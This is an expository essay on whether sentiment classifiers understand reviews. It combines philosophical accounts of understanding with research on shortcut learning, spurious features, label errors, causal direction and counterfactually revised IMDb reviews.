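In "Understanding Why" (2016), Alison Hills describes understanding as control of the relation between a claim and its reason. A person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, give the reason for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. In a standard example, a child learns from a parent that faulty wiring burned their house down. The child can repeat the reason but may not know how wiring starts a fire or how to prevent another one.

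For the horror review, this account requires a classifier to label the review, explain the label, understand someone else's explanation, and then handle the review of the blender that everyone expected to break. A fine-tuned BERT classifier fails because it can't explain anything, while a chatbot can at least try all four tasks.

A system may have some of these abilities without the others. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When it then had to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft", although the first ended with "out". Asked separately, it correctly answered that these words don't rhyme. Similarly, a chatbot might explain overturned expectations perfectly and still label reviews by the word "horror". On Hills's account,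 it would have some of the abilities and lack others, which seems sensible. It is less obvious that a system without words should fail automatically.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account of moral understanding cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. Similarly, perhaps nobody can fully understand the horror review without having dreaded a film and enjoyed it. If so, a text-only model fails because it lacks that experience, as in Mitchell and Krakauer's example of the word "tickle", and testing its grasp of the sentence will not change that.

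### Connections and compression

Jonathan Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin are more interested in how people understand a whole subject than in how they understand single facts. Kvanvig argues that someone can know many facts about a war without understanding it, because understanding requires seeing how the facts support and explain each other. Elgin agrees that understanding belongs to a connected body of thought, but adds in *True Enough* (2017) that parts of it may be false. Physicists, for example, use the ideal gas model to understand real gases, though no real gas fits it exactly.

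One could test for connections by asking a system several questions about the same review, such as whether the writer enjoyed the film, whether they expected to, and whether they would tell a friend to avoid it. A chatbot that labels the review positive and then says the writer would tell a friend to avoid the film has not connected its answers. The statements that Deng and colleagues asked models to judge come close to such a test. A system that gives only one label per review has little to connect, and the giant table has nothing, because each entry would stay the same if all the others were wrong. But a chatbot that misreads the review can give connected answers that are all mistaken, so the answers must also be at least roughly accurate.

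Another group of philosophers thinks that we understand more when we need fewer separate facts. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that the theory of gases as moving molecules improved our understanding because several laws that scientists had accepted without explanation now followed from one theory. Philip Kitcher emphasized using a few patterns of argument repeatedly. Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) treats understanding as a kind of compression. Mitchell and Krakauer's example of Newton fits this view, since one law of gravity explained the motions that Ptolemy needed many circles to describe.

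One can put rough numbers on this. A plain list of the labels of IMDb's 25,000 training reviews takes 25,000 bits, one for each review. A rule that is wrong for a share $e$ of the reviews replaces the list with the rule itself and a record of its exceptions:

$$\text{total} \approx \text{length of rule} + 25{,}000 \times \left[-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\right]$$

The word-counting classifier of 2011 was right on 87.8 percent of the test reviews. Recording the exceptions to a rule that accurate takes about 13,400 bits, compared with about 4,900 for a rule that is right 97 percent of the time. The more accurate rule is therefore the better compression only if it is less than about 8,500 bits longer. BERT is far too long to meet that condition. If BERT compresses anything, it must be compressing a much larger body of language that includes film reviews as a small part.

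The giant table compresses nothing, so on this account it doesn't understand. But a shortcut can compress very well. On the horror fans' website, "anything that mentions horror is positive" is a short rule with few exceptions. Friedman and Kitcher could reasonably answer that a good rule has to cover a wide range of cases, and this one doesn't work for reviews of blenders. If so, compressing one dataset well is only weak evidence of understanding.

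### Acting for a reason

Ana has promised to visit her aunt today. She does visit, but only to borrow the car. The promise was a good reason to go, and her visit was in accordance with it, but she did not go for that reason.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that a reason explains what someone did only if it caused them to do it. For Davidson, a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. A classifier may have neither, but the point about causes still applies. Although every correct label accords with the supporting reason, the classifier gives the label for that reason only if that reason is also the operative one.

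This affects how well a classifier works on new data, as well as whether it deserves credit. Suppose that 85 percent of the horror reviews on the fans' website are positive. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever it finds the word "horror" labels about 85 percent of them correctly. On a general website where 40 percent of horror reviews are positive, the same classifier labels only about 40 percent correctly, because its earlier success depended on a lucky match between the word and the label. A classifier that responded to the praise would do well on both websites.

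Kvanvig argues that someone who happens to pick up the one accurate history book among many bad ones can still understand the history. Similarly, a classifier could understand reviews even if it responds to the right reasons only because its training reviews happened to contain few shortcuts, since how it came to respond to those reasons makes no difference to what it will do with the next review.

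Davidson later noticed that a reason can cause the behaviour it supports without the person acting for that reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls.

Something similar could happen in a classifier. Suppose the phrase "I was wrong" pushes it towards "positive", but only because people who admit mistakes tend to write generous reviews. The right words would then cause the right label for the horror review. But the classifier would also call "I expected to love this film, and I was wrong" positive. So besides showing that a phrase affects the output, one has to check that it has the right effect when the rest of the sentence changes.

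### Using the expected information in the expected way

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) tries to turn ideas like these into a standard for systems that read. Ray Choudhury and colleagues think it is misleading to say that such systems understand, so they define "human-level competence" instead. A system meets this standard if it does the task correctly, relies mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant, and continues to do both when the texts change in ways that would not cause such a person difficulty.

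The system may use patterns that people have never noticed, as long as experts would accept them once they were pointed out. A medical prediction could depend on an unknown interaction between two drugs, but not on the release dates of Marvel films. A classifier would meet the standard for the horror review if it used the expectation and its reversal, and did the same for reviews of blenders.

They tested the standard on systems that answer questions about short texts. One kind of question required a comparison, such as which of two films came out earlier. The system should find both dates and compare them. The researchers changed "earlier" to "later", so that the other film became the right answer, and then tried similar words that did not occur in the training questions. The other kind required working out whom a word such as "he" refers to. For 100 of these questions, they added a sentence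 to the text so that someone else became the right answer.

The scores show how closely a model's answers matched the words of the right ones, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Comparison, original | Comparison, reversed | Comparison, reversed with unfamiliar words | Reference, original | Reference, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
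| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

Reversing the comparisons barely lowered the larger models' scores when the words were familiar. With unfamiliar words, all but the smallest model did much worse than on the originals. Guessing between the two films would score about 50, so BERT-base did little better than chance. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised particular words and had not learned what comparing two things means. The edited reference questions were hard for every model.

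These results come from models that date from 2018 and 2019, and they don't show that later models would fail in the same way. Checking whether a system relies on the relevant information is a more lasting difficulty. The researchers used two methods to estimate how much each word mattered to the answers, and the results conflicted. When they hid words one at a time and measured the effect, RoBERTa-large matched the expected reasoning on comparisons in 67.0 percent of cases and BERT-small in 16.3 percent. A method based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input, gave 33.8 percent for RoBERTa-large and 86.3 percent for BERT-small. The researchers suspect that the gradient method was unreliable, but they also consider that it may have been right and that BERT-small's heavy reliance on the comparison word was a fault.

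The expected reasoning is also hard to specify in advance. Block's Martians might read a review competently in a way no human reader would have predicted. The standard allows for this by letting experts approve an unfamiliar method afterwards, but someone must first find out what the method is.

### Whether anyone can do without the distinction

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who have to decide when to trust a model can't just drop the word "understanding" and talk about something easier to measure. In their main example, a doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. If she won't ask whether the model has understood the disease, she needs another question that would help her decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

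A mathematical description of the model won't help a doctor decide whether to trust its diagnosis, because the description fits good and bad diagnoses equally well. Calling everything the model does pattern matching won't help either, because she would still need to know which pattern matching to trust. The model could score 95 percent on a medical benchmark while relying on shortcuts. Its record on similar patients would be better evidence, but which patients count as similar depends on what is wrong with this one, which she is still trying to find out.

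So she has to ask about the process that produces the diagnoses, and her questions correspond to philosophical accounts of understanding. She has to ask whether the process responds to the things that would change the course of the disease (Woodward and Strevens), whether it still works when the details vary (Hills), whether its answers about symptoms and treatment fit together (Kvanvig and Elgin), and whether it has found a general rule (Friedman and Kitcher). Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has redrawn the line between understanding and parroting without using those words. They call this the reintroduction argument.

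One view they argue against is deflationism, which holds that language models never understand anything and that we should describe them in statistical terms. They count Bender and Gebru as deflationists. Their argument works well against anyone who thinks that "it's all statistics" settles the matter, since that is equally true of the models the doctor should trust and those she shouldn't.

It works less well against a deflationist who accepts the distinction, calls one side of it "reliable pattern matching", and reserves "understanding" for something that involves experience or communicative intent. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a new name makes no difference if people draw the same conclusions from it. But people draw more conclusions from the word "understanding" than the doctor needs. If a colleague explains a disease well, she assumes that the colleague can also diagnose it. Queloz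 and Beckmann warn against assuming this of language models, in which many mechanisms of uneven quality compete to produce each answer. They want to keep the word and change what people infer from it. A deflationist could reasonably prefer a new word, which would mislead fewer people. Either way, the doctor would need to know the same things about the model.

They also argue against the view that only results matter. That view is adequate for some uses. Suppose a company wants to know what share of 100,000 film reviews is positive. It has a classifier label them all, and people check a random sample of 1,000 labels and find 950 correct. The classifier's accuracy on the whole set is then very probably between 93 and 97 percent, however it works, so nobody has to ask what it understands. The same is true of mathematical proofs that a computer has checked in Lean, because the checking is the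 reason to trust them.

When the company uses the classifier on blender reviews, whether the 950 correct labels are still good evidence depends on how the classifier produced them. It may do just as well on blenders if it responded to expressions of praise, but it won't if it relied on the names of admired directors. The company can avoid this question by paying people to label 1,000 blender reviews, which may well be cheaper than finding out how the classifier works. The doctor, by contrast, has only one patient and may not learn whether the diagnosis was right until after she has acted on it.

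## Why a high sentiment score can come from the wrong features

Developers usually train a sentiment classifier on reviews and their labels, without the reasons for the labels. The classifier has to find features that predict the label, and the name of a film's genre may help predict it, just as an expression of praise does. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two, and a held-out test set from the same source often doesn't show which one the classifier uses.

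### What the loss rewards

The loss on a single review is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. Training tries to minimise the average over all $n$ training reviews, known as the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a review and $y_i$ is its label. Any feature that helps predict the labels can reduce this average, even if it has nothing to do with the writer's opinion.

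Suppose that 1,000 training reviews contain the word "horror" and 700 of them are negative, while the reviews without the word are half positive and half negative. A classifier that looks only for "horror" has to give all 1,000 reviews the same probability $q$ of being negative. Its average loss on them is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

If 70% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative, the classifier's average log loss on them depends on $q$, the probability of "negative" it gives them. The loss is 0.69 if the classifier ignores the word and sets $q$ to 0.5, and it is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.7. A logistic model adds up the weights of the features it finds and converts the total into a probability. To give 0.7, the total must equal the log-odds $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Since the other reviews are evenly split, the model has no general leaning towards either label, so the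 whole 0.85 becomes the weight of "horror" towards "negative". "Dreadful" would get the same weight if 700 of 1,000 reviews with that word were negative.

This happens with real reviews too. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes simple word-weighting models trained on about 1,700 IMDb reviews. "Horror", "script", "minutes" and "effort" were among the strongest signs of a negative label, while "romantic", "life" and "my" counted towards a positive one. Kaushik and colleagues point out that standard statistical learning has no concept that separates such words from those that express an opinion.

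A more capable model might also learn a feature that always predicts the right label. "Horror" would then add no information, but the model may still use it, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They made up 1,000 training examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number was always 1 or −1, according to the label. Another was 10 or −10, and its sign matched the label in 90 percent of examples. The rest were noise. A linear model trained with the usual loss got every training example right. It got fewer than 40 percent right on new examples in which the larger number's sign matched the label only 10 percent of the time, even though the first number still matched the label every time.

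The size of the shortcut explains this. A weight of 0.1 on it changes the output as much as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature, and gradient-based training with this loss tends towards solutions with small weights. So the model used the shortcut for the roughly 900 examples where it worked and memorised the noise in the others, which didn't help on new data. Something similar could happen with reviews, because the word "horror" is probably much easier for a network to pick up than an overturned expectation, though nobody can say that it is ten times easier. Puli and colleagues also tried loss functions that push the model towards similar confidence on all examples. These made models rely less on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, so the preference for shortcuts comes from the training method as well as the data.

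Using fewer labelled examples does not necessarily help. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned the 2019 model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only 16 examples per label, phrased as fill-in-the-blank prompts like those in its pretraining. In one test set, the two sentences always shared their words, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". The model was right 98.7 percent of the time when the implication held and 7.4 percent when it did not, where guessing would have scored 50. Sixteen examples per label offer little opportunity to learn to treat shared words as a sign of implication, so the model may have learned this shortcut in pretraining, which uses the same kind of loss as the fine-tuning.

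### What makes a feature spurious

The loss depends only on which features and labels occur together, so we need something else to distinguish "horror" from "dreadful". Kaushik and colleagues suggest using causes, and call a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Changing "horror" to "romantic" leaves the horror review positive, but changing "wrong" to "right" makes it negative. A shortcut is a spurious feature that predicts the label in the training data.

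*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a feature can predict a sentiment label without determining the sentiment. The feature and the label may have a common cause. For example, people who like romantic comedies may give higher ratings to every film than people who like horror. The way researchers select the data may also create the link. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then "horror" will predict a positive label. The same word can therefore predict a positive label in one dataset and a negative label in another, although its meaning is the same in both.

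Veitch and colleagues turn the causal idea into a condition on the classifier. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the film's genre. Let $X(z)$ be the review as it would have been if the genre had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

apart from exceptions that have probability zero. The one-word model above fails this condition, since it gives the horror review a 0.7 probability of being negative and the romantic version 0.5.

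A classifier that labels every text positive is invariant to every edit, so invariance alone does not show that a classifier uses the right features. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests, where an irrelevant edit should not change the prediction, from sensitivity tests, where a minimal edit that reverses the correct label should also reverse the prediction.

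Listing the words that predict the label does not identify spurious features, as Eisenstein (2022) shows with invented restaurant reviews in *Informativeness and Invariance*. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, although replacing it would not change the sentiment. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "wasn't" and "delicious" may each predict nothing alone, although changing either one reverses the meaning.

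The same would be true of "hate", "love", "wrong" and "right" if the four versions of the horror review were equally common. Each word would occur in one positive and one negative version, so it would not predict the sentiment on its own. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify the harmful correlations without knowing something about the task.

Some words help determine a review's sentiment but don't settle it on their own. "Not" is common in negative reviews and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but its effect depends on what follows it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features of this kind from wholly irrelevant ones and argues that they are more common in language tasks. Making a classifier invariant to "not" would be a mistake, because the classifier has to use the word together with those around it.

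"Love" is a similar case. Frees and Pollack (2025) report in *CausalSent* that IMDb reviews containing the word have an 18.4 percent higher chance of being positive. But the word also appears in plot summaries, as when a reviewer mentions the girl a character loves and then calls the actor awful. Frees and Pollack trained a network to estimate the effect of the word itself, adjusting for the rest of the text, and got 2.9 percent. They had tested the method by adding "artichoke" to the start of some reviews and flipping labels, so they knew that word's true effect. The estimate for "love" is still rough because few reviews differ by only one word. But if it is approximately right, most of the word's predictive power comes from the text that tends to accompany it.

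### Why the test set misses the fault

If a shortcut and the supporting reason point to the same label in 950 of 1,000 test reviews, and the reason is always right, then a classifier that uses only the reason scores 100 percent and one that uses only the shortcut scores 95 percent. Only the other 50 reviews can distinguish the two classifiers, and such reviews are rare in the test set because they are rare in the source.

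A score of 95 percent alone doesn't show whether a classifier used the reason or the wrong features, because a classifier that used the reason but sometimes misread it could also make 50 mistakes.

Label errors make the comparison harder still. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a classifier to flag 1,310 of IMDb's 25,000 test labels as suspicious, then showed each of these reviews to five people. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three people agreed with it, which gave 725 errors, or 2.9 percent of the test set. For Amazon reviews, they estimated 3.9 percent from a sample. Both figures probably miss some errors, because nobody checked the labels the classifier did not flag.

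At the IMDb rate, about 29 of our 1,000 test labels would be wrong. What this does to the scores depends on which reviews have the wrong labels:

| Test labels | Classifier that uses the reason | Classifier that uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 95% |
| 29 wrong, spread evenly | 97.1% | 92.4% |
| 29 wrong, all among the 50 awkward reviews | 97.1% | 97.9% |

In the last row, the classifier that uses the shortcut scores higher because it gets all 29 mislabelled reviews wrong, and its wrong answers match the wrong labels. This is an extreme case, but label errors may well be more common among awkward reviews, since sarcasm and mixed feelings confuse people as well as classifiers.

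The 2.9 percent figure may overstate how many labels are wrong. Most of the five people agreed on the opposite label in only 173 of the 725 cases. In the other 552, no answer had a majority, so many of these reviews may be ambiguous. If we count only the clear errors, about seven in 1,000 labels are wrong, and the classifier that used the reason would stay ahead no matter which reviews were mislabelled.

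Even so, the best scores are now so high that doubtful labels matter. A classifier with 98 percent accuracy on IMDb disagrees with 500 of the 25,000 labels. Since 725 labels are doubtful, it must agree with at least 225 doubtful ones. Some of that agreement could be luck or a fair reading of an ambiguous text, and some could come from patterns in the errors. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of such patterns in image datasets. On mislabelled pictures, larger models predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often.

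### What causes a sentiment label

So far, the right label has meant the one the text supports. That definition fits the Stanford treebank, where readers assigned the labels, better than IMDb, where reviewers may have chosen their ratings before writing their reviews.

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues call a task causal if the model predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal if it predicts a cause from its effect. They class review sentiment as anticausal because the writer's feeling leads to the text. Veitch and colleagues take the same view of star ratings. But a treebank label is an effect of the text.

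A third possibility is that something outside the review causes both the text and the rating. If a review complains about the principal, the principal might have lowered the rating, but the sentence itself did not. In *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026) studied 677,210 reviews of American schools and treated what parents and others wrote as a sign of what the schools were like. After adjusting for the rest of the text, they found that perceptions of the administration and of academic performance had significant effects on a school's ratings.

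In *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a GPT-3 model's predictions changed with the prompt's account of how a review and its rating came about. In one prompt, a customer chose a rating and then wrote the review to explain it. In another, the customer wrote the review first and rated afterwards. In the third, an outsider read the review and guessed the rating. Accuracy was similar for all three, but the model was noticeably more certain when the rating came first. On about a fifth of 10,000 Yelp reviews, the prompts did not all produce the same answer. One of these reviews came from someone who had not eaten at the restaurant but had walked in and found Bill Clinton eating there. The model guessed one star with both customer prompts and five stars, the correct rating, with the outsider prompt.

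### Fast and slow reviewers

The same group then tried to find out which order real reviewers follow. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) started from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They suppose that a fast reviewer has a feeling, picks a rating, and then writes a review to justify it, while a slow reviewer sets out the good and bad points before deciding on a rating.

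To tell these apart, they used the peak-end rule. Kahneman and others had found that people's memory of an experience depends mostly on its most intense moment and its end, and much less on its average. Lyu and colleagues therefore expected a fast reviewer's rating to match the strongest and last sentences of the review, and a slow reviewer's rating to match the average of all the sentences. They used a classifier to give each sentence a score $s_i$ from 1 to 5, and compared two distances from the star rating $y$:

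$$d_{\text{average}} = \left|\,y - \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_n}{n}\right| \qquad d_{\text{peak-end}} = \left|\,y - \frac{s_{\text{peak}} + s_n}{2}\right|$$

The peak is the score farthest from 3, the neutral point. If $d_{\text{average}}$ is smaller, the review counts as "review first". Otherwise, it counts as "rating first".

One four-star restaurant review has sentence scores of 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The average of all five is 3.91, which is 0.09 from the rating. The average of the peak and the end is 3.14, which is 0.87 from the rating. Because the average of all five is closer, the review counts as "review first". But the last sentence praises the food by advising people to ask for two dipping sauces because one won't be enough. The classifier scored it as a complaint, perhaps because of "won't". If that sentence had scored 4.6, the distances would be 0.51 and 0.64, and the case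 would be much less clear. So the method for finding what caused the label depends on a sentiment classifier that may itself use the wrong features.

This method classed 44 percent of the Yelp reviews, 46 percent of the Amazon reviews and 61 percent of a set of app reviews as "rating first". These figures can't be checked, because nobody asked the reviewers what they had done. Also, the peak-end rule is about how people remember experiences, and a reviewer who weighs everything up may still end with a strong verdict.

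Lyu and colleagues then gave models 1,000 Yelp reviews with three prompts. A plain prompt just asked for the label. The other two described a customer who had written the review first or chosen the rating first. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which reflect both how often a model is right when it predicts a rating and how many reviews with that rating it finds:

| Model | "Rating first" reviews: plain prompt | Review-first prompt | Rating-first prompt | "Review first" reviews: plain prompt | Review-first prompt | Rating-first prompt |
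|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 16.4 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| LLaMa-7B | 37.7 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 27.3 | 55.2 | 36.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 55.8 | 54.7 | 71.2 | 37.8 | 52.7 | 35.1 |
| GPT-3 | 65.4 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 | 38.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.1 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 58.6 | 60.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4 | 62.6 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 58.6 |

On "rating first" reviews, the matching prompt beat the plain one for every model. The largest gain, 32 points, was for GPT-2 XL, which did very badly without it. But the mismatched prompt, which told the wrong story, also helped most models on these reviews, and it helped GPT-3.5 as much as the matching prompt did. On "review first" reviews, the matching prompt did better than the mismatched one for only three of the six models. Describing a customer often seems to help, but the evidence that the order of events matters is weaker.

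The high scores on "rating first" reviews also have a simpler explanation. The method selects reviews whose strongest and last sentences agree with the stars, and such reviews are probably easier to label whether or not the writer chose the rating first. All of these models are also old, and a newer model might respond differently to the prompts.

### If the review is a justification

If reviewers often form their opinion of a film before they write, the causal definition of a spurious feature needs adjusting. Changing "wrong" to "right" in a finished review changes neither the writer's opinion of the film nor the star rating, so the definition, taken literally, would make every word in the review spurious.

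Eisenstein notes that one can reverse the question and ask which parts of the text would have been different if the label had been different. A writer who had hated the horror film would not have written "I was wrong", but would still have called it a horror film. This gives the same answers as before for those two features, but not for every feature. Some IMDb reviews state their rating in the text, such as "3 stars out of 10". An unhappy writer would have given a different number, so the number is not spurious. But although the number is a reliable sign of the writer's feeling, it is not the reason for it, so a classifier that looked only for the number would learn nothing about why anyone liked a film.

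The reasons a reviewer gives may not be what caused their opinion. Someone who disliked a film because they saw it after a bad day might write that the plot was slow, and believe it. A model that learns which remarks go with which ratings therefore learns how people justify their feelings, which may not be what caused them. This does no harm if the label only means "this text expresses approval", but it limits what the model can learn from reviews about why people like films.

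The direction of causation also affects how well a classifier works on text from a new source. Suppose that 10 percent of people who liked a film write "it was fine", and so do 5 percent of those who didn't. On a website where half the reviews are positive, a review with this phrase has a 67 percent chance of being positive. On one where only 20 percent are positive, the chance is 33 percent. People express their feelings in the same way on both sites, but the best guess changes from positive to negative. Jin and colleagues argue that moving a classifier to a new source should therefore be harder for anticausal tasks than for causal ones. They found that the results of about 30 published studies were consistent with this.

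How to check for shortcuts also depends on what causes the label. Researchers can't observe counterfactual invariance directly, because they don't have a romance version of every horror review. But Veitch and colleagues worked out what an invariant classifier's outputs must look like in ordinary data. If the label causes the text, then among reviews with the same label, the outputs must have the same distribution for horror films as for other films. If the text causes the label, and genre and label are linked only through a common cause, the outputs must have the same distribution for horror films as for other films across all reviews.

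These requirements can conflict. In the earlier example, 30 percent of horror reviews and 50 percent of the others were positive. A classifier that labelled every review correctly would meet the same-label requirement but not the overall one. Training it to meet the overall requirement would force it to make mistakes.

Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT and Amazon clothing reviews. They added meaningless letters to "the" and "a" that correlated with the ratings, then trained the model to predict the ratings while penalising violations of one requirement or the other. With the same-label penalty, which fits star ratings, swapping the added letters changed 1.4 percent of predictions. With the overall penalty, at best 2.8 percent changed, and accuracy fell. When the model had to predict from unaltered reviews whether a product was clothing, the wrong penalty made it more sensitive to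 irrelevant changes in sentiment words.

### Asking about the opinions themselves

A positive or negative label holds very little information, so a classifier can get it right in many ways. Deng and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Flan-T5 in 2023 on SOUL, a benchmark in which models judge statements about a review and justify their answers. It has 15,028 statements about 3,638 reviews from Yelp and IMDb. The annotators who wrote the statements were told to cover mixed feelings, motives and reasons, not only whether the reviewer liked the product.

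One review in the benchmark sarcastically praises a film called *Raptor Planet*. The reviewer calls the graphics amazing and the editors geniuses for using the same shot throughout, and thanks the channel for another classic. A classifier that counted pleasant words would label the review positive. A reader has to notice the sarcasm to tell that one of the statements about the review is false.

People judged 99.2 percent of the statements correctly. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 with no training on SOUL, scored 81.7 percent. ChatGPT scored only 72.1 percent, partly because it often answered "false" when the review did not show whether a statement was true or false. When Deng and colleagues asked it to justify its answers, its accuracy rose to 78.0 percent. Justifying answers lowered the accuracy of T5, a smaller model they had fine-tuned on the task, from 77.9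 to 74.5 percent. Having to give reasons apparently helped ChatGPT read the review, though this does not establish that the reasons it wrote were the ones it used.

These results are dated. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) lists only Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as tested on SOUL. Gosai and colleagues describe a broader comparison on 26 datasets, in which large language models did well on simple sentiment labels but worse than small fine-tuned models on tasks that needed a deeper reading. That comparison is about as old, so neither the gap between models and people nor the lead of small models is a good guide to what current systems can do.

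A harder benchmark can also have shortcuts. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a well-known set of sentence pairs but showed it only the second sentence of each. It still chose the correct label out of three 71.9 percent of the time, because the people who wrote the sentences had favoured certain words for certain labels. Something similar could happen in SOUL if, for instance, annotators tended to use stronger words in false statements. Training a model on the statements without the reviews would test this. If it did much better than chance, part of a high score on SOUL could come from the wording of the statements alone.

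## What happens when a small edit reverses the sentiment

Reviews in which a shortcut and the supporting reason point to different labels are rare but easy to write. Changing "wrong" to "right" in the horror review is enough to distinguish a classifier that relies on the overturned expectation from one that relies on the word "horror". Researchers call a text a counterfactual revision when it has been edited as little as possible to make the opposite label correct.

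### Paying people to reverse film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues found "horror" among the strongest signs of a negative IMDb review. They also collected 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews. They left out the longest fifth of the IMDb training reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. They then recruited editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each editor saw a review with its label reversed, and had to make a few changes so that the text fitted the new label and still made sense, without changing anything unnecessarily. Editors earned 65 cents per review and spent about five minutes on each.

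Two people edited each review. The researchers read the revisions over four weeks and rejected about 2 percent because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. That left 60 reviews without a usable revision. They randomly chose one revision for each remaining review and divided the pairs of original and revised reviews into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 488 for testing.

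They noticed eight common kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Presenting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" becomes "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "realistic" gets quotation marks and "who are they kidding?" |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape" becomes "predictable landscape" |
| Replacing a modifier | "captivating" becomes "mind numbing" |
| Inserting a phrase | a film with hardly any action now also gives no reason to keep watching |
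| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" becomes "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Taking a different view | "not all of the story makes full sense" becomes "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | three stars out of ten become eight |

Adding "supposed to be" reverses a sentence but keeps its word of praise, so a classifier that counts pleasant words would miss the change.

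Two editors of the same review usually changed different words. On average, both editors changed only 25.5 percent of the places that either one changed. The overlap was 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2 percent for the longest ones. A revision therefore shows one way to reverse a review, and the edited words are not necessarily the only ones that carry the sentiment.

### How far the scores fell

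Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on the 1,707 original training reviews, then tested them on the 488 original test reviews and their revisions. Naive Bayes and the SVM (support vector machine) are simple models that give each word a weight. The Bi-LSTM is a small network that reads the words in order. ELMo and BERT are pretrained models. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
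|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |

The SVM's score on the revised reviews is no better than guessing. An editor may change a dozen words in a 200-word review, but the SVM still adds up the weights of all the others. If much of the total comes from words like "script" and "minutes", the total will hardly change. A larger training set can make this worse. When the researchers trained Naive Bayes on 19,000 original reviews, its score rose to 84.3 percent on the originals and fell to 42.8 percent on the revisions.

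In another experiment, they deleted the edited words from the original training reviews and trained the models on the rest. The remaining text was compatible with either label, so it should not have taught the models much about sentiment. But the SVM still labelled 57.8 percent of the intact test reviews correctly, and the Bi-LSTM 60.2 percent. Both did slightly better than guessing, presumably by using shortcuts. BERT scored 49.2 percent, so it apparently learned nothing useful from the remaining text.

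BERT lost only 5.2 points on the revised reviews, compared with 29 for the SVM. Both had learned from the same labelled reviews, so the difference must come from the models themselves or from pretraining. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT benefited from pretraining on much more text, where the accidental patterns in 1,707 film reviews may not hold. If BERT already represents praise and blame in some usable form, it only has to learn from the labelled reviews which is called "positive". But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because ELMo was also pretrained and lost 15.2 points.

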